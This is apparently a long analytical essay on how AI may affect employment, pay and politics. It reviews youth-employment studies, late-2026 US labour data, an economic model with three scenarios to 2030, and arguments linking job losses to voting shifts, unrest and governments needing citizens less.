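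The timing is easier to test in Sweden, because its central bank raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release. The general drop in Swedish job advertisements fits the date of the rate rise better. But within the same employers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 5.5% relative to less exposed ones by early 2025, while employment of people over 50 rose. Higher rates can therefore explain why young people found fewer openings across occupations, but those in exposed occupations may have done worst for another reason.

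ADP's clients may also be unusual, and the firms in the sample are larger than average. In a much larger national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data over about the same period. The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The ADP result is therefore more credible for office-based industries but a poor guide to the whole economy.

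### Do the firms that use AI cut the jobs?

If AI is replacing beginners, it should be doing so mostly in firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this in Denmark, where the statistics office can link survey answers to tax records. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the chatbots arrived.

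A Danish study found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. This holds even for daily users and for people who said they saved a lot of time. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, which suggests that something other than adoption caused the decline.

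The same comparison in American data gives the opposite result. Résumés covering 65 million workers show that junior employment fell sharply at firms that had advertised for people to build AI into their operations, relative to firms that hadn't, mainly because the adopters slowed their hiring. But the adopters in the two comparisons aren't really alike, since a firm that recruits specialists to install AI is probably changing more than one that tells its staff they may use a chatbot.

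The Danish comparison could also miss some of the damage. An advertising agency may stop hiring juniors because its clients now write their own copy with chatbots, even if the agency has never used one. The Danish records are good evidence about chatbots, but they end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work by themselves, so they are weak evidence about what firms have been buying since.

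Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8% of chatbot users took on entirely new work where the employer did nothing to promote AI, and about 17% did where the employer actively promoted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that 35% of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output or checking compliance, including teachers trying to detect homework written by a chatbot. Reinstatement of this kind gives people work, but detecting chatbot-written homework is not a gain for society. The few users who switched occupations gained more, with earnings growth 12 percentage points faster than that of other workers.

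### Other countries and broader measures

Evidence from other European countries is mixed. Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail* cites figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, showing that employment of people under 30 in information technology in France fell 7.4% in the year to late 2025 while the sector's output kept growing. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe, yet Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) describes a comparison of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed and unexposed occupations that found no displacement so far.

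The Budget Lab at Yale's analysis of the whole American workforce, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the 2025 edition found little change in the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI, or in the share of the unemployed who had come from exposed occupations.

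This conflicts with the ADP results less than the headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 points among those people amounts to at most about 1.2% of all employment in the sample, spread over three and a half years. Job growth among older workers can easily hide that. Unemployment statistics also can't identify many of the beginners whom nobody hired, because they never had an exposed occupation to report.

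Like the research on Chinese imports, all these comparisons measure how exposed workers do relative to others, so they can't detect changes shared by both groups. If rejected marketing graduates compete for shop jobs and push down pay there, the comparison group does worse too, and the measured gap understates the harm. If AI makes firms richer and they spend the money on builders and nurses, the gap widens even though nobody in an exposed occupation has lost anything.

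### Pay

The handloom weavers' pay fell before their jobs disappeared, and Acemoglu expects something similar now. In Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), he predicts that AI will affect wages more than employment, because the American labour market is flexible and the safety net is weak. He adds that nobody has convincing evidence of a wage effect yet.

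The limited evidence on pay is mixed. Economists at Apollo, an investment firm, found that inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in other occupations, but only eleven occupations counted as highly exposed. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* cites a finding by Indeed, the job-advertising site, that advertised pay for exposed jobs rose 5.7% relative to other jobs after ChatGPT's release. The relative increase falls to 2.4% when Indeed compares jobs with the same title and seniority.

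The ADP records suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations for people who stayed with the same employer, while older workers who changed employers got slightly better starting pay. Indeed's advertisements show what employers offer new hires, whereas ordinary wage statistics mostly cover people who stayed. Both differences are small, though, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in these occupations.

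### The American labour market in late 2026

Nothing in the national job figures looks like a wave of automation. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month over the twelve months to September. They added 165,000 in October. International Business Times UK reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was only 4.0%.

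Weak job growth is a less reliable sign of trouble than it once was. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that the economic growth of the past two years should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month, more than it did. He blames the shortfall mainly on a lack of workers caused by tighter immigration policy, and if he's right, AI has little to do with it. Morgan Stanley estimates that 50,000 new jobs a month are now enough to keep unemployment steady, and two Federal Reserve economists think the number may be close to zero.

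Layoffs are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an average of 195,000 people a week filed new claims for unemployment benefits in early November, which Goldman Sachs calls the lowest level in the series' history. Hiring is also slow, and Goldman's economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. It suits people who already have a job but is miserable for those trying to get their first one.

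Companies do blame AI for some layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted 116,175 announced cuts in the first eight months of 2026 for which employers cited AI, or 22% of all announced cuts. It had counted 54,836 in the whole of 2025. But American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so 14,500 a month is about 1% of layoffs. (Most layoffs never make it into a press release, which is why the same cuts are 22% of one total and 1% of the other.)

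The count could be too high or too low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to having hired too many people. But the count also leaves out employers that cut jobs by not filling vacancies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI have been losing them at higher rates, which would be a change from the pattern of reduced hiring.

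Goldman Sachs economists expect one more year of slow hiring and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect. Joseph Briggs, one of the economists, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI during the transition, and argues that automation displaces people mostly in recessions. Managers who have put off reorganising a department for years will do it when sales fall. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator fell in steps during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards.

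The harm from the job losses Briggs estimates would depend on how quickly they happened. Nine per cent of about 160 million payroll jobs is a little over 14 million. If those losses were spread evenly over ten years, they would add 120,000 layoffs a month, 7.5% more than usual. If they all came in a two-year recession, they would add 600,000 a month, well over a third more than usual, when other employers had stopped hiring. By Davis and von Wachter's estimates, each of those workers could also lose about twice as much in earnings.

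Not everyone agrees that the layoffs are only delayed. Narayanan compares office work to a sandwich whose bun grows while the meat shrinks, with more checking and supervision around a smaller core of real work. The writer Richard Hanania lists reasons managers keep people they don't strictly need, such as having someone to share the blame. Those motives are real, but they are weakest in a recession, so they are about as consistent with Goldman's forecast as with Hanania's scepticism.

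### Gradual change or an early stage of something sharper?

If the change is gradual, exposed occupations should shrink mainly through retirement and slow hiring. The gap for young workers would level off as students chose other subjects and employers created new entry-level jobs. Layoffs would stay low outside recessions, and experienced workers would keep their pay. In a sharp transition, the gap would keep widening and spread to older workers. Layoffs would rise in exposed occupations even while the economy grew, and people who lost those jobs would take longer to find new ones or leave the labour force.

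These two futures can look the same for several years. AI was involved in about 1.4% of task instances in late 2025, by the estimate of Korinek and colleagues. Suppose that on one path it gains another 1.4 points every year, while on the other it doubles every year:

| Late in | Steady increase | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2027 | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 2028 | 5.6% | 11% |
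| 2029 | 7.0% | 22% |
| 2030 | 8.4% | 45% |

In late 2026 the paths are identical. A year later they differ by 1.4 points of all work, which is less than economists can measure reliably today. By 2030 one economy has barely changed and the other has handed AI a part in almost half of its work. (Korinek and colleagues have simulated what different paths would do to unemployment.)

The best sign available now is how fast the gap for young workers is widening. It reached 15% in the first 32 months after ChatGPT's release and grew by another 4 points in the next 11, a roughly constant pace that has, if anything, slowed slightly. This is evidence for gradual change. But AI agents became widely used only towards the end of that period, and employers usually take more than a few months to redesign their staffing.

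The employment gap could spread to older workers even if AI never displaces another person, because the young people who were not hired get older. A 24-year-old whom nobody hired in 2023 will be missing from the occupation's 27-year-olds in 2026 and its 30-year-olds in 2029. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations is already about 5 points behind the least exposed fifth. That difference could be noise, the effect of missing beginners getting older, or the start of displacement among older workers.

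Layoffs in AI-exposed occupations during a healthy economy, or experienced workers taking large pay cuts to find new jobs, would be much harder to attribute to causes other than AI. Neither has shown up in the national data. If Goldman is right that firms wait for a recession to cut jobs, the layoffs and pay cuts won't appear until one starts, and economists will then have to separate the effects of AI from ordinary recession layoffs.

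## A model of the United States economy to 2030

The same rise in AI use could cause a lot of unemployment or hardly any, depending on how much of that use replaces workers, how fast pay adjusts and how easily people change occupation. Korinek and colleagues combined these factors in one model of the American economy and simulated it month by month to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, which assume modest, substantial and extreme change. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, so the extreme one shows what would follow from extreme assumptions and is not a forecast.

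The Anthropic Institute, which published the model, belongs to Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful. But the company doesn't have a single position on jobs. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has warned of 10% to 20% unemployment. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* (2026) notes that this is close to the extreme scenario. Peter McCrory, one of the model's five authors, says the disruption hasn't shown up yet, according to Fortune (2026). Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

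### From tasks to unemployment

The first step calculates the productivity gain from AI. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, so AI is involved in 12% of all task instances. Each of those instances becomes 57% more productive, which is a gain of 0.45 in natural logarithms. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45, and then by labour's 60% share of income, gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Acemoglu's ten-year projection used the same calculation with smaller inputs.

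GDP rises by 8.3%, with roughly 3 points coming from productivity and 5 from extra capital. Automated tasks need equipment, so businesses buy chips and data centres to do the work, and the people who used to do it can produce something else. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

The model then divides AI use into automation and augmentation. Automation moves a task's entire wage bill to the owners of capital, however small the cost saving, though new tasks can return some of it to workers. The substantial scenario has one new task for every four automated, and the extreme scenario has none. Augmentation can also reduce the demand for workers. If AI makes contract reviews cheaper, clients order more of them, but at the model's elasticity of 0.5, the extra orders use only half of the labour saved.

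Employers of cognitive workers then cut back, first by not replacing people who leave. Normally about 0.6% of cognitive workers leave each month, or 7% a year. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by only about 1% a year, so ordinary departures should account for nearly all of the decline. The harm would mostly come from a lack of job openings, much as it already does for young Americans in exposed occupations. In the extreme scenario, the number of workers employers need eventually falls faster than people leave, and employers start laying off staff.

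Displaced workers look for jobs in the rest of the economy, but at a disadvantage. Based on how often unemployed people changed occupation between 2010 and 2019, Korinek and colleagues estimate that searching outside one's own group is 17% as effective as searching inside it. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, for two reasons. First, among unemployed people who find a job, 28% of sales and office workers find it outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 10% of managers and professionals, so the average doesn't fit every group. Second, switching should get harder when very many people try it at once. Both reasons are sensible, but the 4% is a guess, since nothing like the extreme scenario has happened.

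How quickly pay falls determines how much of this becomes unemployment. If the pay of cognitive workers fell at once to the level where employers wanted to employ them all, there would be almost no extra unemployment. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that pay closes half of the remaining gap to that level each year, and that employers cut jobs to make up the difference.

### The three scenarios

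All three start from the same readings for mid-2026, when AI is involved in 1.4% of task instances. The baseline for comparison is an economy that never gets AI, grows 2% a year and has 3.8% unemployment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
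| Share of all task instances involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
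| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to about ten months of ordinary growth, spread over several years. Few people would notice it. The substantial scenario is a boom, with growth above the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com years. The labour share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment stays low by historical standards, so this would be a large change without much of the turbulence that people fear. (The median answers in an accompanying survey of American adults lead to results close to this scenario.)

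In the extreme scenario, unemployment passes its annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). This scenario requires the share of task instances involving AI to double every nine or ten months for three and a half years.

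The reviewers disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Anthropic reports that some saw the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show. One reviewer, Ben Moll, has since dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within a decade, in an essay with Alex Imas. Moll thinks such growth needs several things to go right together, including record-breaking adoption, enough demand for the new output and no major AI-related cyber incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). He suspects that people in the industry extrapolate from their own part of the economy to the whole.

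### Who gains and who loses

The extreme scenario makes the country a third richer, and almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Suppose national income without AI would be 100 in 2030. The published results then imply roughly this division:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | 37 | 26 | −31% |
| All other workers | 23 | 34 | about +50% |
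| Owners of capital | 40 | 73 | +81% |
| Total | 100 | 132 | +32% |

(The middle column doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

Total labour income barely changes, because workers get three-quarters of their old share of an economy that is a third larger. Within that total, about 11 points move from cognitive workers to other workers. Plumbers and nursing assistants do very well, because demand for their work rises with the rest of the economy and few displaced office workers manage to move into those jobs.

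Replacing cognitive workers' lost income would cost about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. The economy's gain would be almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so the money would exist. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, told NPR that policymakers would have options that are "unimaginable today".

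The table slightly overstates the conflict between workers and owners by treating them as separate people. Many managers and professionals own shares or have pensions invested in them. But these holdings are very unevenly distributed, and a 26-year-old analyst who has just lost her first job probably has hardly any.

### What slow pay and scarce capital do to the results

Economists have no agreed figure for how fast pay adjusts, and the extreme scenario is very sensitive to it:

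| Part of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% (the assumption used) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Unemployment stays low in the top row only because people keep their jobs by accepting a little over half the pay they would have had. The evidence on how readily pay adjusts is mixed. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests a figure of 90%. But new hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers who find new jobs typically take losses of 10% to 20%. Korinek and colleagues choose 50% because pay falls in big shocks. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, and inflation lowered real wages by several per cent within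 two years after 2021. If they are wrong, I expect the figure is too low, because an office that can stop hiring can save money more easily that way than by cutting everyone's pay.

The other sensitive assumption is how easily the economy can add capital. When machines take over tasks, demand for capital rises and so does the rent its owners can charge. If more capital arrives quickly, the rent stays low and workers share in the gains. The model measures this by how much the capital stock grows, in per cent, for each 1% rise in rent. These are the results for the extreme scenario:

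| Growth in capital per 1% rise in rent | GDP, compared with no AI | Average pay, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (the assumption used) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

In the top row the average worker is worse off, even though GDP is a fifth higher.

The 3% assumption looks generous in dollar terms. The model's economy holds capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and the extreme scenario needs 56% more capital than there would be without AI. That is about $66 trillion at 2025 prices, nearly all of it added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. It averages around $18 trillion a year, about half of what the country would produce, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3% is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would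 imply, but they argue that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. Falling chip prices would also help, but the model can't represent them because it has only one kind of capital.

Even so, the top row alone requires about $39 trillion. A shortage of capital would reduce growth and pay, so the published figures for both in the extreme scenario are probably too optimistic.

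Workers can also lose badly without extreme technology. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and difficulty in changing occupation, and assume that capital is scarce, as in the top row. GDP is 7.2% higher, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84% of the economy's gain, which would be much harder to ask of those who gain.

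### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots and assumes that AI affects only cognitive work, so workers can still move into other occupations, where employment and pay rise. Capable robots would raise output further but leave workers fewer of these jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. Because there are so few robots today, the omission probably matters little by 2030 but a great deal afterwards.

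The model includes almost no feedback from research. Its research budget is a fixed share of GDP, apart from a small upward trend, so a richer economy does more research, but the results take decades to build up. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger than without AI. The model also takes the rate of AI progress as an assumption, so AI that improves AI can't make progress faster than assumed. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound. Another model, described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, gives growth above 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, compared with 15.4% here at a similar level of automation. Stronger feedback would matter most in the milder scenarios, because it could move an economy that starts in the substantial scenario towards the extreme one.

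The model also leaves out slumps in demand. Nolan notes that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, whether or not anyone can buy it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how demand could fall short. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the cost savings, but other firms lose most of the sales when those workers spend less. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate more than is good for all of them together. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds that the top fifth of American earners account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending and hold many of the most exposed jobs. Chen presents this as a stress test, in which fast adoption and slow creation of new tasks can turn a manageable decline into a spiral.

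Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to a similar scenario from the research firm Citrini. He argues that it covers workers' loss of income but leaves out what happens when the services they used to provide become cheap. Customers who pay less for legal advice have more to spend on other things. The extreme scenario's numbers partly support him, since total labour income holds steady and businesses need enormous amounts of new equipment. A slump would be more likely if that investment stopped while the layoffs continued.

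That could happen in a financial crisis, which the model excludes as well. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* describes AI companies and their suppliers borrowing heavily, some of them against hardware or data-centre leases, and warns that the boom could reverse abruptly if investors become less willing to fund it. Chen points to the $13 trillion American mortgage market, where lenders have assumed white-collar incomes are stable. A crash would raise unemployment, lower output, and slow AI down by cutting off the money for chips.

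Government policy could change the results in almost any direction. Retraining and wage insurance would reduce unemployment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* lists opposition to data centres and a pause in AI development among the model's omissions, and either would slow both growth and job displacement.

The model treats workers crudely, in ways that partly offset each other. A displaced accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, so the model omits the lasting losses that displaced workers suffered in Pennsylvania. But nobody in the model leaves the labour force, so it may overstate the official unemployment rate.

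Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. If work becomes cheaper and customers respond by buying much more of it, jobs in those occupations could increase. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) tests this in a separate simulation of a labour market that AI workers enter. Extra unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points when demand responds weakly to almost nothing when it responds strongly. The unemployment result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that demand responds weakly, which may be right for bookkeeping but wrong for software.

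### What would show the path before 2028

Korinek and colleagues say that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Their equations suggest that the extreme path, at least, would be visible sooner. Working them through to the start of 2028 gives approximately these values (the growth and labour-share figures ignore delays in finding new jobs, which would lower growth somewhat):

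| By the start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of task instances involving AI | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 48% | 82% |
| GDP growth during 2027 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7% |
| Fall in the labour share since mid-2026 | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 3 points |

The modest and substantial paths would still be hard to tell apart, though growth of 7% could be distinguished from both. The two paths differ by one percentage point of growth, which an ordinary good year could easily produce, and the gap in AI use would be too small to measure reliably.

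On the extreme path, growth would already be running at about 4% a year in late 2026. The third quarter's annual rate of 4.3% fits that, but the second quarter's 2.2% doesn't. GDP is also an unreliable early signal. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that the figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count heavy spending on equipment, but can also understate its wider effects on productivity. A data-centre boom could therefore look like the extreme path for a while even if AI had not taken over any office work.

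The model's inputs are better evidence than its outputs. Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 56.1% of businesses paid for AI tools in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month, but this figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. It would be more useful to measure repeatedly how much of the work in a given occupation people do with AI, how much of that runs without a worker, and how much time it saves after someone has checked the results.

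The most useful labour-market measures are how quickly unemployed cognitive workers find jobs and how many find them in other occupations. The scenarios differ greatly on both, and the monthly household survey already collects the data. Chen expects hiring freezes to come before layoffs and pay cuts, so falling vacancies together with longer job searches in exposed occupations would be an early warning, at least outside a recession.

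If growth is still near 2% in 2027 and AI is still involved in only 2% or 3% of task instances, the economy won't reach the extreme scenario by 2030. It could get there a few years later, since the model doesn't depend on the date.

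## How economic disruption could become political disruption

Mass unemployment would be harmful on its own, but for the century to be turbulent, the disruption would also have to spread from the labour market into politics. That could happen in at least three ways. People who lose out may turn to radical parties, or to violence. Governments that no longer depend on workers may stop looking after them. And new weapons, new concentrations of power and other problems may arrive faster than governments can deal with them. Economists have measured how job losses from imports and robots change votes, but applying those findings to AI is conjecture, as is most of the rest of this argument.

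### How job losses change votes

The best American evidence comes from places that lost factory jobs to Chinese competition. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison behind *The China Syndrome* from local labour markets to congressional districts. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House of Representatives rose 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure to that competition than in one at the 25th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 23 points.

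The Republicans' share of the vote didn't rise. They seem to have gained votes in close districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats gained votes in districts that were already safe for one party. The new winners were mostly conservative Republicans, and they mostly replaced moderate Democrats. Contributions in exposed districts also grew by an extra 35% from left-wing donors and 23% from right-wing ones, with no clear change among moderates.

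The gain in seats appeared only from the 2010 election onward, when the surge in imports was largely over. If AI follows the same pattern, the political effects could come years after the job losses, so a few elections without a similar shift would be weak evidence that voters don't mind the losses.

The effect on presidential elections was smaller. Exposed counties gave the Republican candidate about one percentage point more in both 2008 and 2016, and neither estimate is quite significant at the usual 5% level.

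Robots seem to have had an effect of similar size. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, measured how far each county swung towards Donald Trump between 2012 and 2016. Counties with high robot exposure swung 1.3 points further than counties with low exposure. The gap falls to 0.8 points after controlling for demographics, industry and trade, and to 0.4 points when comparing only counties in the same state.

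Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had stopped growing before the 2016 election. Autor and colleagues calculate that she would also have won those states if the rise in Chinese imports had been half as large. They can both be right because Trump won each state by less than a point, so any factor that shifted the margin toward him by a point was decisive, and there were probably a dozen such factors.

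In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption elsewhere, to rule out local booms and slumps as the explanation. Radical-right parties won 1.8 percentage points more of the vote where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a large effect given their average share of 5.7%.

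Anelli, Colantone and Stanig also looked at about 100,000 individual voters. For each one, they estimated which jobs a person of that age, sex and education would have had in that region before robots arrived. This method covers people who never got a factory job as well as those who lost one. Voters more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy, felt they had less political influence, and were more likely to support the radical right. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), found that the link to radical-right support holds after controlling for nativism, cultural traditionalism and views on globalisation.

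Left-wing parties gained no support when people lost income, even though they promise redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that these promises have lost credibility and that unions, which used to bring factory workers to the left, have weakened. People may also blame immigrants for losses caused by automation. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues cite, participants who had to choose whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

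Job losses can shift the vote by a percentage point or two, which can flip many seats when districts are close. How much of this applies to AI is unclear. Autor and colleagues think trade had such a strong political effect because it hit particular towns and kinds of workers, whereas the office workers AI threatens live in every large city. But the AI shock could be bigger. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007.

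Like the research on jobs, the voting studies would also miss a change of mood across the whole country.

Robots differ from imports in one hopeful way. Import competition wiped out whole industrial districts, but firms that buy robots tend to thrive. Colantone points out in an article from Bocconi University that these firms generate money that governments could redistribute. The same should be true of firms that adopt AI, provided governments tax them.

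### Turchin's forecast of unrest

A two-point swing towards a radical party can change a government, but it is still ordinary politics. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, predicted something worse in a 2010 letter to *Nature*. For reasons unrelated to AI, he expected political instability to grow in the United States and western Europe over the following decade.

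Turchin's theory builds on Jack Goldstone's work on early modern revolutions. It holds that three pressures build up before a crisis. Ordinary people's wages grow more slowly than the economy, wealthy and educated people grow in number faster than the positions they hope to fill, and the state runs short of money and trust. Turchin measures each pressure and multiplies the three together. If all three double, political stress rises eightfold, but if one stays close to zero, the system remains fairly calm however high the other two rise. Disappointed elites matter because they have the education and contacts to organise other discontented people.

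The forecast did well. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed it in 2020 and found that demonstrations and riots had become more common in the United States and several western European countries. A mob stormed the US Capitol a few months later.

Critics have good reasons to be unimpressed. The historian Robert Darnton told *Nature* in 2012 that most historians had given up on general laws of history after a century of failed grand theories. The American forecast also relied on a cycle of violence with only three peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and the one due around 1820 never came. "Elite" and "living standards" can each be measured in many ways, so a researcher could choose the measures that make the theory fit the past. And if unrest had a 50% chance of rising even if the theory were false, a correct forecast should at most double the odds that the theory is right.

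If Turchin is right, though, AI looks dangerous. Graduates who can't find entry-level office jobs are close to what he means by surplus elites, and a falling labour share means wages are falling behind output. It is less clear whether AI would also weaken the state's finances.

### Governments that need their citizens less

In 1812, the British government sent around 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machines. It had to trust the soldiers to follow orders against people from much the same background as their own. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't have to rely on people to carry out such orders.

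*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars. Even dictatorships need people for these things. This need gave governments a reason to build schools and helped push some of them to extend the vote. If AI does the work, the need fades, and nobody knows how well voting would protect people without it.

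Kulveit and colleagues describe three changes in particular:

- **Taxes.** A government that lives off AI profits has less reason to keep its people healthy, educated and productive.
- **Force.** Soldiers and police can refuse an order or side with a crowd, but automated ones would not, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it starts.
- **Law.** If AI drafts and interprets the rules, they may become too complicated for people to follow or challenge.

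People could lose political influence without anyone planning it. A country that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't, so each government has a reason to automate. Companies face the same pressure. The obvious remedies can also shift the problem rather than solve it. If the government supports displaced workers, they come to depend entirely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent, and that it could lead to human extinction if people can no longer obtain the resources they need to live.

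This argument includes no measurements. Its closest real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. Many are autocracies, but the evidence that oil is the cause is disputed. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

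Pensioners are another apparent counterexample to the theory. Most of them do no paid work and no government plans to send them to war, yet Social Security and Medicare are among the best-protected programmes in American politics. Voting can evidently protect people the economy doesn't need. The reply is that human officials, judges and police still carry out what voters decide, and AI would replace those people. That seems fair, but it means the danger depends less on how many jobs AI takes than on whether governments use it to replace the people who keep them in check. Legislatures could forbid that, though they would give up some efficiency.

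*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that in these scenarios AI progresses without interruption while humans steadily lose power. The two won't necessarily happen together, because data centres need investors, electricity and planning permission, and a country in political breakdown might not keep providing them.

### What AI could do to public finances

The comparison with oil states also assumes that the government gets rich from AI, which might not happen under current American law. Income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and the owners of capital pay relatively little tax on what they earn.

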